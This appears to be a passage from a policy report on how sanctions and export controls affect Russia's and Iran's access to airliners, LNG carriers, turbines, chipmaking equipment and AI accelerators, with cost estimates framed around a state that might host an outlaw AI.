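An arms ministry at war may pay a doubled price when most buyers would buy less or do without. Russia imported only 13 per cent fewer Chinese ball bearings after their unit value doubled, although its demand had probably grown and it had lost many of its Western suppliers.

For such a buyer, a premium works like a tax. The state still gets the good but has less money to spend on other things. Russia imports at most about $3.6 billion of the most sensitive chips a year. If it pays double the normal price for all of them, the premium comes to $1.8 billion, around 0.6 per cent of its total spending on imports, which a government that values its missiles can afford.

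Firms with less political support cannot always pay. Egorov and colleagues found that firms that had relied on imports that were later sanctioned were 1.3 percentage points more likely to stop reporting sales, which probably means some of them closed. Firms that had at some point held military contracts also lost output, so military work apparently did not guarantee a firm its supplies.

A high premium also attracts smugglers. A trader in Hong Kong who can sell a chip for twice its normal price has more reason to risk being blacklisted, so the premium helps maintain the supply. If the premium falls, enforcement may have weakened, but Russia may also have found more sellers or needed fewer parts.

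These studies can measure a premium only on goods that someone sold. A machine that Russia could not buy at any price has no entry in the customs records, so the average premium leaves out the cases where the controls worked best.

### The share of the total cost

How much a premium hurts depends on how much of the final product's cost goes on the controlled goods:

rise in total cost = share of cost spent on controlled goods × premium

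Suppose a missile costs $1 million, including $20,000 of controlled chips. If the price of the chips doubles, the missile costs $1.02 million, and a budget that used to buy 100 missiles buys 98. If the chips sell at a premium of 300 per cent, the missile costs $1.06 million and the same budget buys 94.

An AI data centre is very different because AI accelerators and their servers make up most of its cost. The shares in this table are illustrative assumptions, not measured costs.

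| Project | Assumed share spent on controlled goods | Rise in cost at a 100% premium | Rise in cost at a 300% premium | What the old budget buys at a 300% premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 2% | 2% | 6% | 94% |
| Machine shop | 40% | 40% | 120% | 45% |
| AI data centre | 70% | 70% | 210% | 32% |

A doubling of component prices would be much harder to absorb in a cheap drone than in the missile, because the motor, camera and electronics may make up most of the drone's cost rather than a small share.

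A large state could probably afford the premium on a data centre too. If one would normally cost $3 billion, a 300 per cent premium on 70 per cent of the bill would raise that to $9.3 billion, about 3 per cent of what Russia spends on imports in a year. The same bill would be more than four times the $2.1 billion that North Korea's hackers might eventually keep from the $6.3 billion Binance theft of October 2026. A small state hosting an outlaw AI could therefore be priced out of a large data centre even if smugglers were willing to supply it, while a state the size of Russia would be stopped only by a shortage of accelerators.

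## Goods that Russia and Iran cannot get in useful quantity

Since denied goods leave no trace in customs records, the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as idle aircraft and gas plants running far below capacity. A good counts as denied if it meets three tests:

- Demand: the target wanted the good and would have bought it.
- Scale: the target could not obtain or replace the good in the quantity its use requires.
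- Cause: sanctions explain the lack, rather than a shortage of money, skills or customers.

The cause test is the easiest to forget. Russia has none of the world's most advanced chipmaking machines, for example, but it had none before the sanctions either.

### New airliners in Russia

In February 2022 Russian airlines were leasing 515 Boeing, Airbus and Embraer aircraft from foreign companies, according to UA.News' *Russia has extended the right of airlines not to return Boeing*. Russia let the airlines keep them, and 407 are still in the country. In November 2026 the Transport Ministry proposed extending this permission to the end of 2028, as Meduza's *Russia moves to let airlines keep flying foreign-leased planes they never returned* (2026) reports.

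Boeing and Airbus have delivered no new airliners to Russia since the invasion. Importers brought in at least 28 foreign aircraft in 2024, according to customs data in Verstka's *We Can Help and Deliver*, but most were small or business planes and only a handful were airliners. The Insider describes an Airbus A320, built in 2011, that flew from storage in Istanbul to Oman in April 2026 and reached Moscow a month later under a Russian registration.

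Russian factories have not filled the gap. The government planned 127 new airliners for 2023 to 2025 and received 13, twelve of them small Superjets, according to Dagens' *Russia's Passenger Aircraft Fleet Faces Severe Shortages*. The larger MC-21 was meant to replace the Boeings and Airbuses, but it relied on foreign engines and a foreign composite wing. The manufacturer had to redesign it around heavier, costlier Russian parts, according to Roslyakov's *Russia Is Betting on the MC-21 to Reverse Its Aviation Decline* (2026). Series production has slipped to 2027.

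Even Russia's own Superjet had a partly French engine. Replacing it with a Russian engine costs over 2 billion rubles per aircraft, and Aeroflot warns that without a subsidy the fleet of about 160 will shrink (Meduza's *Aeroflot fears Superjet fleet will shrink without state help replacing engines* (2026)).

Russia has also tried to lease aircraft with crews and maintenance included. It asked Vietnam in 2026, but any deal would involve Airbus or Boeing jets and expose the Vietnamese airline to secondary sanctions, according to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Russia asks Vietnam for planes due to crumbling fleet* reports that Ethiopia had already refused for fear of such sanctions.

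### Spare parts and engine overhaul

Spare parts for those aircraft do get through. The Finnish broadcaster Yle put the total at €1 billion, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Has Imported 1 Bln Euros in Sanctioned Aircraft Parts Since 2022* (2025). China alone supplied at least $961 million of parts in the four years to February 2026, about four times as much as in the previous four, according to United24 Media's *India Tied to Supply Chains Sending Sanctioned Aircraft Parts to Russia*. Other parts came through India, and Investigate Europe's *Boeing and Airbus shipments passed on to Russia via India, despite sanctions* found that more than 40 per cent of those cargoes seemed to have started in the United States. Airlines also strip parts from some aircraft to keep others flying.

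Getting an engine overhauled is harder than smuggling in a part, because an overhaul needs a specialised workshop, test equipment and the maker's manuals. United24 Media's *Sanctions Ground Over a Third of Russia’s Long-Haul Passenger Planes* reports that Iran now repairs landing gear for Russian airlines, but that attempts to repair engines there have made limited progress.

CargoForwarder's *Russia keeps grounding aircraft* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the newspaper Kommersant counted 673 aircraft at Russia's eleven largest airlines and found about 130 out of service. Airlines normally have about 10 per cent of their aircraft in maintenance at that time of year, so around 63 more were out of service than usual. The state-owned Aeroflot group had 37 of its 349 aircraft out of service, close to the normal rate, while the other airlines had 93 of 322 and so accounted for almost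 all of the excess. Aeroflot may get scarce parts first, as missile factories seem to with scarce chips.

Sanctions don't explain every idle plane. S7, Russia's largest private airline, had 33 planes out of service after trouble with the Pratt & Whitney engines on its A320neos. Problems with these engines have grounded aircraft worldwide. Vietnam, which is under no such sanctions, had 13 per cent of its commercial fleet on the ground in December 2025 because of Pratt & Whitney's recall, according to Việt Nam News' *28 aircraft grounded due to engine shortages* (2025).

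But leaving out S7's entire excess of about 23 aircraft would still leave some 40 in Russia. Airlines elsewhere can also send the engines away for repair, which S7 cannot legally do, though a workshop visit can take 200 to 300 days, according to Euronext's *Airlines get grounded jets flying again, engine bills linger*.

Long-haul aircraft are in worse shape. Fewer than 60 of Russia's 93 Western wide-body jets were in use in February 2026, according to Verkkouutiset's *Viranomaiset myöntävät*. In 2022 the transport ministry forecast that the number would fall to 52 by 2030.

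Some evidence suggests a milder shortage. JBizNews' *Russia’s Airlines Keep Flying as Shadow Parts Network Beats Sanctions* reports that the number of working Airbus and Boeing aircraft has barely fallen since 2023 and that domestic seat capacity is close to its 2021 level. The Moscow Times reports that the aviation regulator counted 1,088 of 1,135 aircraft as operating in October 2025, which would leave only 4 per cent idle. That count also covers smaller airlines, and may include aircraft that have valid papers but are waiting for an engine.

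A shortage of planes, rather than of passengers, probably limits Russian air traffic. *Russia revives retired aircraft* (Fliegerfaust) reports that Russia's transport minister expects traffic in 2026 to stay near the previous year's 108.5 million passengers because the fleet is not growing. Domestic trips fell by 3.8 per cent in 2025, which the airlines' association blamed mainly on the shortage of planes (Goble 2026, *Russian Airlines Carried Nearly Four Percent Fewer Passengers Domestically in 2025*).

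New Western airliners therefore pass all three tests, as does engine overhaul for much of the fleet outside Aeroflot. Spare parts fail the scale test. Russia has kept its airlines flying for almost five years mainly because it already had the aircraft.

The decline may speed up. The head of Russian aviation warned that the country could lose 339 aircraft in five years in the worst case, according to The Moscow Times' *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* (2025). Only 109 are foreign-made, so much of the predicted loss is due to the age of Russian-built planes.

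The ban has weakened in neighboring Belarus. In November 2026 Belavia, the national airline, said the United States had cleared it to buy Boeing parts and software directly, according to Aviation Week's *Belavia Says U.S. Has Cleared It To Resume Boeing Parts Purchases*. If Washington doesn't check where the parts go, some could end up in Russia.

### Iran's airlines since 1979

Iran's airlines have had the same problem for much longer. American restrictions have kept them from buying new Boeings for most of the period since the 1979 revolution. The restrictions usually block new Airbuses too, because these contain enough American parts to need a US licence.

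The 2015 nuclear deal provides unusually good evidence that sanctions had kept Iran from buying new airliners. Once the United States allowed sales, Iran Air ordered about 200 aircraft from Airbus, Boeing and the turboprop maker ATR. It had received three Airbuses and eight ATRs when the United States left the deal in May 2018, and five more ATRs arrived in early August, just before American sanctions returned. Iran clearly wanted the aircraft and the makers were willing to sell them, although financing had also been slow and Iran might not have received all 200 even if sanctions had stayed lifted.

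Iranian airlines buy old aircraft through intermediaries. Mahan Air obtained nine Airbuses through an Iraqi airline in 2015, and five secondhand Boeing 777s reached Iran through Cambodia in 2025. These purchases have kept the airlines operating but have not made up the shortfall in working aircraft. In 2021 an official of Iran's airline association said about half of the country's roughly 330 airliners could not fly, mostly for lack of parts and engines.

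### Ice-class carriers for Arctic LNG 2

Arctic LNG 2 is a Russian plant that liquefies natural gas so that ships can carry it. For much of the year, only Arc7 carriers, which can break ice up to two metres thick, can collect the gas. The Zvezda shipyard was meant to build 15 of them, but only three ice-class carriers were available to the plant by August 2026, according to MarineLink's *Russian Ice-class LNG Carrier heads out via Northern Sea Route* (2026).

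The Maritime Executive's *Putin Visits Zvezda Shipyard Building Arctic 2 LNG Tankers* says the tanker order has shrunk to five ships. The original plan relied on South Korean shipbuilders and French subcontractors. After they withdrew, Russia had to build separate plants near the yard for the ships' thrusters and large steel sheets.

Berliner Zeitung's *Von EU-Sanktionsliste gestrichen* reports that the consultancy Rystad expected Arctic LNG 2 to produce about 5 million tonnes in 2026, although its two production lines could make 13.2 million. The older Yamal LNG plant nearby provides a rough check on whether a shortage of ships explains the gap. It has 14 Arc7 carriers and shipped 20.4 million tonnes in 2025, about 1.5 million per carrier. At that rate, three carriers would move 4.4 million tonnes a year, close to Rystad's forecast. Six carriers, counting one older ship and all five from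 Zvezda, would move about 8.7 million. The comparison is approximate because Yamal also uses ordinary tankers and sends much of its gas on shorter trips to Europe.

A lack of buyers has at times been a bigger obstacle than a lack of ships. The plant loaded several cargoes in 2024 but found no buyer until August 2025, because buyers feared American sanctions. China has since taken the gas. The fleet serving the plant grew to 18 tankers by August 2026 (Staalesen, 2026, *Expanding Russian tanker fleet exports more Arctic LNG to China*). Shipments east through the Arctic, including cargoes transferred in Kamchatka, reached 1.54 million tonnes between June and November, up from 0.87 million a year earlier (Kommersant, *Газ высокой восточности*).

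Novatek, which controls the plant, has also taken over at least two lighter ice-class carriers from a Japanese operator. The EU had sanctioned both ships, then delisted them after receiving guarantees that they would not serve Novatek's two Arctic plants. MarineLink's *Novatek Acquires Two Ice-Class LNG Carriers* reports that they have since changed owner, flag and name. These ships can help in summer but cannot replace an Arc7 carrier in winter. For now, Arc7 carriers pass all three tests, though the shortage eases with each new ship.

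The lack of carriers may soon hurt Yamal LNG too. The EU will ban Yamal's gas from January 2027, so its ships will have to sail to Asia instead. The price-reporting firm Argus calculates that the present fleet could deliver only about 10.1 million tonnes a year to Asia, so Yamal might have to halve its output, according to Kommersant's *Между льдом и Азией*.

### Liquefaction equipment and large turbines

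Iran has the world's second-largest gas reserves but exports no liquefied natural gas (LNG). Qatar, which shares Iran's largest gas field, is one of the biggest LNG exporters. In the 2000s, Iran started building a plant to produce about 10.5 million tonnes of LNG a year, but the German company Linde, which was to supply the technology, withdrew under pressure from sanctions. The plant remains unfinished, and Iran has found no substitute for Linde's technology on that scale.

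Sanctions are a large part of the reason, but Shell and Total also argued with Iran over terms before they left other liquefaction projects there. Iran now runs short of gas at home in winter, so it might have exported less than it planned even without sanctions. Liquefaction equipment passes the demand and scale tests, but there is some doubt about how much of the shortfall sanctions caused.

Russia got further because much of the equipment for Arctic LNG 2 arrived before the bans took full effect. The American company Baker Hughes stopped delivering turbines for the plant, so Novatek turned to a Chinese manufacturer. According to Berliner Zeitung, sanctioned ships were bringing the last power modules from China. The third of three planned production lines is still missing.

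Sanctions have been less effective at denying Russia and Iran large turbines for power stations. In 2017 Siemens found that four turbines it had sold for a plant in southern Russia had gone to Crimea, where EU sanctions barred them. Russia has since begun making its own turbines of around 110 and 170 megawatts, and Iran builds similar ones from an old Siemens design. Neither can make the most efficient Western models, which produce over 500 megawatts each. But a country with cheap gas can run several smaller turbines and burn more fuel, so the main effect of lacking large ones is higher costs. A state hosting an outlaw AI could power a data centre in the same way.

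### Lithography machines

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, and has never sold one to Russia. This is weak evidence of successful denial, because Russia probably would not have bought one anyway. Before the invasion, its best commercial plants were more than a decade behind the leaders and lacked the staff and customers needed to use such a machine.

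The case is stronger for older lithography machines, which Russian chip plants did want. Some used equipment and parts have reached Russia through China, and a Russian developer has built a machine that prints features of 350 nanometres, a level the industry reached in the 1990s. Russian-made machines are still far short of what the country's chip plants would need to compete. Sanctions did not create this gap, but they have made it harder to close.

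### Machine tools arrived after all

Russia bought many more computer-controlled machine tools from China after the governments of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan banned sales. The tools had seemed a good candidate for denial in 2022 because Russian factories depended on models from those four places to cut metal for engines and weapons. Chinese customs data show monthly exports of these tools to Russia rising from about $6.5 million in February 2022 to $68 million in July 2023. Even allowing for much higher prices, that is several times as many machines.

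Russia can get machine tools in useful quantity, but it might not be able to get enough of the most precise ones. Chinese makers have struggled to match the best Western machines, and some depend on controllers from Siemens or the Japanese company Fanuc. Some Western machines also lock when they are moved and stay locked until the maker sends a code. Nobody has published a count of how many of the most precise machines Russia still lacks.

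### Suppliers who left by choice

Russia lacks some goods because companies left without being told to. Wiśniewska and Rudnik call these departures corporate boycotts and say companies left mainly to protect their reputations. It can be hard to tell a boycott from a ban when both happen at once. Boeing, for example, stopped supporting Russian airlines within days of the American controls on aircraft parts.

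Iran Air's orders and Belavia's announcement suggest that the law matters more than companies' own choices for aircraft, because companies were ready to sell, or customers expected them to, as soon as Washington allowed it. Companies' choices matter more for consumer goods, though many of their departures from Russia mattered less after it legalised parallel imports. A company that has left by choice usually cannot stop a dealer abroad from reselling its products, whereas a government can prosecute the dealer. Suppliers might leave a state hosting an outlaw AI out of caution before any ban, but without a ban they could also quietly return.

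### What denied goods have in common

The goods that Russia and Iran cannot get in useful quantity might share four features: few companies make them, they are large and traceable, they need the maker's servicing or software, and China has no equivalent. The ratings here are rough judgements.

| Good | Few makers | Large and traceable | Needs the maker's support | No Chinese equivalent | Result |
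|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New airliners | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Denied |
| Engine overhaul | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Denied for much of the fleet |
| Aircraft spare parts | Some | No | Some | Mostly | Obtained |
| Arc7 gas carriers | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Scarce, but increasing |
| Large gas turbines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, for smaller ones | Replaced at a cost |
| Ordinary machine tools | No | Partly | Partly | No | Obtained at high prices |

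Large gas turbines have the first three features, yet Russia found substitutes, which suggests that the lack of a Chinese equivalent matters a great deal. China makes an airliner, the C919, but cannot freely sell it to Russia because the engines come from an American-French company. A Chinese equivalent therefore helps only if China can build it without parts from the sanctioning countries.

Aircraft spare parts have few Chinese equivalents, but Russia still gets them because they are small and many dealers handle them. Traceability helps only when someone asks where a part is going. GA Telesis, an American parts supplier, received many suspicious enquiries after the invasion and began asking which airline and aircraft each part was for. Its founder said that the buyers usually stopped replying, according to The Insider. Even a careful company can lose track of an aircraft, however, and the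 A320 that reached Moscow in 2026 had once belonged to GA Telesis. Airliners are slow to smuggle and easy to notice because they are large, so Russia can get only a few a year when it needs dozens.

AI accelerators also have few makers, but they are small enough to smuggle by the crate. They are probably closer to aircraft parts than to airliners, unless the buyer needs so many that the shipments become hard to hide.

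## Making chips at home in Russia and Iran

A state that cannot buy enough chips can try to make its own. Russia already makes simple ones and has been promising better ones for over a decade. Iran has much less chipmaking capability to start from.

### From a design to a finished chip

Engineers first draw the circuit with specialised software, most of it from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and Germany's Siemens. They often license ready-made parts of the design, such as a processor core from the British company Arm. A mask maker then copies each layer of the circuit onto a glass plate called a photomask.

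At the factory, machines coat a round slice of silicon, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the wafer, and other machines etch the pattern into the surface or add thin films of metal and insulator. The machines repeat these steps for dozens of layers, and each layer must line up almost perfectly with the one below. Workers then cut the wafer into chips, put each chip in a package with electrical contacts, and test it.

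ASML and two Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon, make nearly all the lithography machines. Japanese firms also make most of the light-sensitive chemicals, and the American company KLA dominates the market for tools that check whether the layers line up. A plant needs spare parts and servicing from such companies for as long as it runs.

A process node, such as 65 nanometres, is a generation of chipmaking technology. The number once roughly matched the size of the smallest features on the chip, but for recent nodes it is mostly a marketing name. At a smaller node, more transistors (the switches that do the computing) fit in the same area, and each uses less energy. Leading chipmakers reached 65 nanometres in the mid-2000s.

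### What Russian plants make

Mikron, in Zelenograd near Moscow, is the only Russian company that mass-produces chips at nodes down to 90 nanometres, according to *About the company* from its parent, Element Group. Mikron's chips go into products such as transport cards and car electronics.

A second Zelenograd chipmaker, NM-Tech, says it can make 130-nanometre chips and is developing a 90-nanometre process. It took over the factory of a bankrupt firm, Angstrem-T, including equipment bought from the American chipmaker AMD. In 2023 a state bank gave it a credit line of 116 billion rubles, but its revenue in 2024 was only 649 million rubles. It plans to reach full capacity in 2028. An earlier government plan put that capacity at 15,000 wafers a month.

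A consultant quoted in CNews' *Таинственный российский производитель чипов* (2026) estimates that Russian plants process about 8,000 wafers a month, while the country needs around 30,000 for these older types of chip. Russia would still be short even if NM-Tech added its full 15,000. Boyko (2026), in *Производство структур на пластинах*, reads a chart by the accounting firm PwC as showing world capacity of about 33 million wafers a month, which is roughly 4,000 times what Russia processes.

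These chips are still useful because factories, power grids, cars and some weapons use 130-nanometre parts. But a Russian wafer costs about $4,000, four times as much as a Chinese one, according to *Российская Объединенная микроэлектронная корпорация может заработать 2,6 трлн рублей на чипах* (2026), so few customers would choose it freely. Mikron made a loss in 2025 and has pledged buildings and equipment as collateral for more than 11.6 billion rubles of loans, CNews reports.

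### How Baikal and Elbrus lost their manufacturer

Russia's most capable processors came from Taiwan. The Russian firms MCST and Baikal Electronics designed the Elbrus and Baikal lines, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made almost all of them at 28 nanometres. TSMC stopped deliveries almost immediately after the invasion of Ukraine. Urusov (2023), in *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard*, reports that Taiwan then banned exports to Russia of chips that run faster than 25 megahertz, have more than 144 contacts or process at least 32 bits at a time. Almost every modern processor meets at least one of these criteria.

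More than 300,000 finished or partly finished Baikal processors were stranded in Taiwan, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. The Russian government considered moving production to the Chinese companies SMIC and Hua Hong, but the companies feared secondary sanctions. In March 2022, the American commerce secretary had threatened to essentially shut SMIC down if it supplied Russia.

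A new manufacturer would not have solved the problem quickly, because each factory has its own design rules. Urusov thinks moving a chip to another factory is only slightly easier than designing it again. Baikal also needs Arm licences for its next processors, but Arm cannot sell it any because Britain sanctioned Baikal in May 2022. Mikron could not simply take over either, because at 90 nanometres the same circuit would cover roughly ten times the area it does at 28.

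Sanctions ended the supply of processors that customers wanted and TSMC was already making. This is a clearer case of denial than the most advanced lithography machines, which Russia had never owned.

### Lithography machines, promised and delivered

The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center (ZNTC) is developing Russia's own lithography machines with Planar, a company in Belarus. In September 2025 Element said that one of its companies would receive the first 350-nanometre machine. In August 2026 CNews reported that ZNTC had handed it over. A month later, CNews' *Раскрыт покупатель первого российского серийного литографа. Поставка до конца 2026 года* (2026) reported that the first customer was instead Mapper, which would receive its machine in December, and that Element's company was second. The later report is probably right, since it gives details of both orders.

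Mapper makes sensors and can process at most 5,000 small wafers a year. ZNTC's machine can print one layer on 63 somewhat larger wafers an hour, so it could print a layer on a full year of Mapper's wafers in about 80 hours. The first delivery will therefore be a useful trial but add little to Russia's chip production.

In 2024 Russia's industry minister said ZNTC's 130-nanometre machine would be ready in 2026, according to www1.ru's *In the future, it is planned to reach a topology of 90-65* (2024). ZNTC completed the prototype stage that August, five months late. It still has to test the machine and hopes to sign its first sales contracts in 2027. Russian plants have about 25 to 40 ageing foreign machines of this class and may need 15 to 25 new ones by the early 2030s.

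A 90-nanometre machine is further off, and Boyko expects one fit for production late this decade or in the early 2030s. It needs very precise lenses made from materials such as calcium fluoride, and he doubts that Russia has ever made such lenses. In 2025 the industry ministry cancelled several tenders for materials that these machines need, including calcium fluoride crystals, according to CNews' *В 2026 году Россия начнет работать над следующим поколением литографа* (2026).

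Russia's gaps go beyond lithography. Mikron has until July 2029 to re-engineer a KLA tool that measures how well a chip's layers line up, and Mikron's version is meant only for the 130-nanometre process. According to Ferra.ru's *В России запустят производство процессоров на 65 нанометровых полупроводниках*, Russia also does not make the larger, 300-millimetre wafers that more modern processes use.

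### The plan for 65 nanometres and beyond

Mikron first tried to reach 65 nanometres in 2011, through an agreement with the French-Italian company STMicroelectronics. Their cooperation stopped in 2014 because of sanctions over Crimea. In 2024 the government told Mikron to start mass production by 2028, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Leap into past* (2024). Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* reports that by May 2026 the target was 2030.

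The more ambitious targets have slipped further. A government roadmap from October 2023, described in bne IntelliNews' *Russia revs up microchip production*, set targets of 28-nanometre chips by 2028 and 14-nanometre ones by 2030. A draft strategy from September 2026 projects a 14-nanometre plant by 2036.

| Goal | Earlier date | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| 350 nm lithography machine in a customer's plant | Announced in September 2025 | Delivery planned for December 2026 |
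| 130 nm lithography machine | 2026 | Prototype in August 2026, sales contracts from 2027 |
| 65 nm chips | 2028 | 2030 |
| 14 nm chips | 2030 | Plant by 2036 |

Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, wrote the draft strategy. In January 2026 it bought 41.9 per cent of Element for 27 billion rubles (about $356 million), and the state conglomerate Rostec kept almost as large a stake, according to Interfax's *Сбер приобрел 41,9% производителя микроэлектроники ГК "Элемент" за 27 млрд руб*. Element makes about half of Russia's electronic components, yet that price values it at only $850 million. By July, Sberbank had raised its stake to 49.8 per cent.

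The strategy would merge Mikron, NM-Tech and other plants into one corporation and invest 1.1 trillion rubles (about $13 billion) in it by 2036. The 14-nanometre plant alone might cost $10 billion, according to an industry source cited in *В России появится завод по производству 14-нанометровых процессоров* (2026). That would leave only about $3 billion for everything else.

The money would also arrive later than first planned. In January the government meant to spend 1 trillion rubles by 2030, but the yearly figures CNews obtained from the draft total only about 770 billion. Most of the people CNews interviewed thought finance could be the main obstacle, because the budget is in deficit and a new levy on electronics will not raise enough. The dates for 28 and 14 nanometres therefore look optimistic. Small-scale production at 65 nanometres by the early 2030s is more plausible, especially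 with used foreign equipment.

### Iran's announcements

Some Iranian universities and companies design circuits and make simple devices in small numbers. But there seems to be no independent record of an Iranian plant that mass-produces modern processors.

Official announcements are a poor guide to whether a country can make its own chips. In June 2023 the Iranian navy showed off what it described as a product of quantum computing. Viewers soon recognised it as a ZedBoard, a development board sold online for a few hundred dollars and built around a chip from the American company Xilinx. Iran's unveiling of a supercomputer, Simorgh, in 2021 does not show that it can make chips either, because a country can assemble a supercomputer from imported processors.

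Recovered weapons are better evidence. The Chinese voltage converter in the Shahed drone recovered in 2023 suggests that Iran's drone makers were still importing parts much simpler than processors, though perhaps only because imports were cheaper. Iran also lacks the head start Russia got from a large Soviet industry and, for years afterwards, access to Western equipment.

### How many old chips would replace one H100?

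Nobody sells a 65-nanometre AI accelerator, but Nvidia made a large 65-nanometre graphics chip for its GTX 280 card in 2008. The chip's published specifications allow a rough comparison with the H100.

| | GTX 280 (2008) | H100 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 1.4 billion | 80 billion |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 2.4 million | 98 million |
| Clock speed | 1.3 GHz | 1.8 GHz |
| Power | 236 watts | 700 watts |
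| Energy per ordinary 32-bit operation | About 250 picojoules | About 10 picojoules |

Suppose engineers could print a modern AI design at 65 nanometres, and that each transistor did as much work per clock tick as in an H100. Then:

chips needed = (80 ÷ 1.4) × (1.8 ÷ 1.3) ≈ 80

Power depends on the energy each operation takes, which is roughly proportional to a circuit's capacitance times the square of its voltage. Capacitance shrinks roughly with the length of the features. The H100 packs transistors 40 times as densely as the old process, so the old process's features are about 6.3 times as long (the square root of 40). If the voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.75 volts, the old process would use about 14 times as much energy per operation. The last row of the table gives a ratio of about 25, but that also includes improvements in design.

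Eighty 65-nanometre chips would therefore need 10 to 17 kilowatts to match one 700-watt H100. The chip count and the power are both probably too low, because the chips would also spend time and energy passing data to each other. Matching an H100 with the original 2008 chip, without a modern AI design, would take more than 1,000 chips and about 250 kilowatts. Nvidia's newer B200 does more than twice as much arithmetic as the H100, so matching it would take about 180 of the redesigned chips.

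About 36 chips this large would fit on a 200-millimetre wafer. If half of them worked, matching one H100 would take between four and five wafers. At $4,000 each, the wafers would cost about $18,000, less than an H100 usually sells for. But a 65-nanometre wafer would probably cost more than $4,000, and the total leaves out memory, packaging and electricity.

This would be hard to do on a large scale. Replacing 100,000 H100s would take Russia's entire present output of wafers for more than four years. The replacement chips would draw 1 to 1.7 gigawatts, compared with 0.07 for the H100s. Russia's data centres had a total of about 2.6 gigawatts of grid capacity in 2024, according to The Russia Program. Russia also cannot yet mass-produce chips at 65 nanometres, and at 90 it would need about twice as many wafers.

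On the same assumptions, if an outlaw AI needed the equivalent of only 100 H100s, its host state could manage with 8,000 old chips and 1 to 2 megawatts of power. Few states have a plant that could make even these chips.

### Does China show that substitution works?

China's SMIC makes chips at about the 7-nanometre level without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which China has never been able to buy. It uses older ASML machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slow and produces many defective chips. Boyko, citing Nikkei Asia, puts China's capacity at 7 and 5 nanometres at about 20,000 wafers a month, with plans for 100,000 within a year or two. He also mentions a rumour that only 30 per cent of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work. Even so, few people expected China to get this far when the United States tightened its controls in 2022.

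But China did this with foreign equipment. Its chipmakers spent almost $50 billion on machines in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI, after several years of buying as much as they could before each new restriction. That is nearly four times what Russia would spend over eleven years under its draft strategy.

China also has a far larger market. It imported about $350 billion of chips in 2023, although many of them were re-exported inside phones and computers. Russia imported about $1 billion a year before the invasion. A chip plant costs much the same to build wherever it is, so Chinese plants can spread the cost over many more customers.

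The gap in skilled workers is harder to measure. More than half a million people worked in China's chip industry by 2020, and SMIC's joint chief executive, Liang Mong Song, had worked at TSMC and Samsung. There seems to be no comparable count for Russia, but critics of Sberbank's strategy list a shortage of staff among its main risks.

China's progress is therefore good evidence that a very large economy can make up for lacking the newest machines if it has already bought enough older ones. We can infer little from it about a country that starts after the controls are in place, as Iran would. Russia's best chance of catching up may be to buy Chinese lithography machines once they are good enough, if their makers fear American sanctions less than SMIC did.

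## AI accelerators under export control

None of the three states can make a modern AI accelerator at home, so any they use came from abroad. Russia's purchases are the best documented.

### The servers from India

In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent 1,111 Dell servers to Russia between April and August that year, for about $300 million. Each server can hold eight Nvidia or AMD accelerators, so the shipments contained about 8,900 accelerators if every server was full.

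In March 2025 Colossus, the main data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, had about 200,000 accelerators. The Indian shipments contained about 4 per cent as many. That would be enough to run existing models for many users or to train a fairly large one, if the buyers put them in one place. The trade data do not show whether they did.

The price works out at $270,000 per server, or $34,000 per accelerator. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) values Nvidia's H100s at about $25,000 each in its list of smuggling cases. Russia may therefore have paid about a third more than normal, a smaller markup than on many ordinary goods. The comparison is rough because some of the servers may have held other chips and a declared value can leave out a middleman's profit.

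### Russia's supply since then

Russian customers spent about 60 billion rubles on AI servers in 2025, according to a director of the server maker Yadro cited in CNews' *В России за год продано серверов для ИИ на 60 миллиардов* (2026). Fplus, a competitor, puts the total at 30 to 40 billion. At the January 2026 exchange rate, these estimates range from about $400 million to $800 million, enough to buy 12,000 to 23,000 accelerators at the price of the Indian servers. Russian customers probably bought fewer top-end accelerators than that, since prices had risen and many AI servers use weaker chips.

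The supply seems to have shrunk sharply. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) reports that the number of AI servers reaching Russia through parallel imports fell from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026, and that delivery now takes six months instead of two. "Thousands" is consistent with the 1,111 servers that one Indian company sent in five months. If "tens" means fewer than 100, Russia received under 800 accelerators this way in 2026, less than a tenth of the Indian company's total.

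These figures come from Kodik, a Russian AI firm, and CNews got them through Oberon, a supplier that may benefit if customers expect a shortage. They cover only whole servers. Yadro and other Russian companies build their own servers around foreign accelerators, so the count would miss any accelerators that traders import separately. Single cards still reach Russia. Vedomosti reported in April 2026 that a Russian delivery service was selling more of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a powerful workstation card, at 892,000 rubles (about $12,000) each.

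Russia caused part of the fall itself. In May 2026 its industry ministry removed about 20 brands of servers and storage equipment from the parallel-import list, including Asus, HPE, IBM and Samsung, according to ServerNews' *Власти России собираются упростить импорт IT-оборудования для ЦОД*. Customs can now seize these goods if they are imported without the brand owner's consent. The order made memory chips scarce just as data centres were trying to replace equipment damaged by Ukrainian drones, and by August officials were discussing how to reverse it. But ServerNews does not list Dell or Supermicro, an American maker of AI servers, among the removed brands, so the order cannot explain why more of their machines did not arrive.

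Prices had also started rising before the order could have had much effect. In the first five months of 2026, the average monthly cost of renting dedicated AI servers in Russia was 64 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to a supplier quoted in CNews' *«Гигант — Компьютерные системы»: GPU-серверы становятся дефицитом из-за спроса на ИИ* (2026). The supplier attributes the rise to growing demand from Russian companies, but AI servers were becoming more expensive in other countries too.

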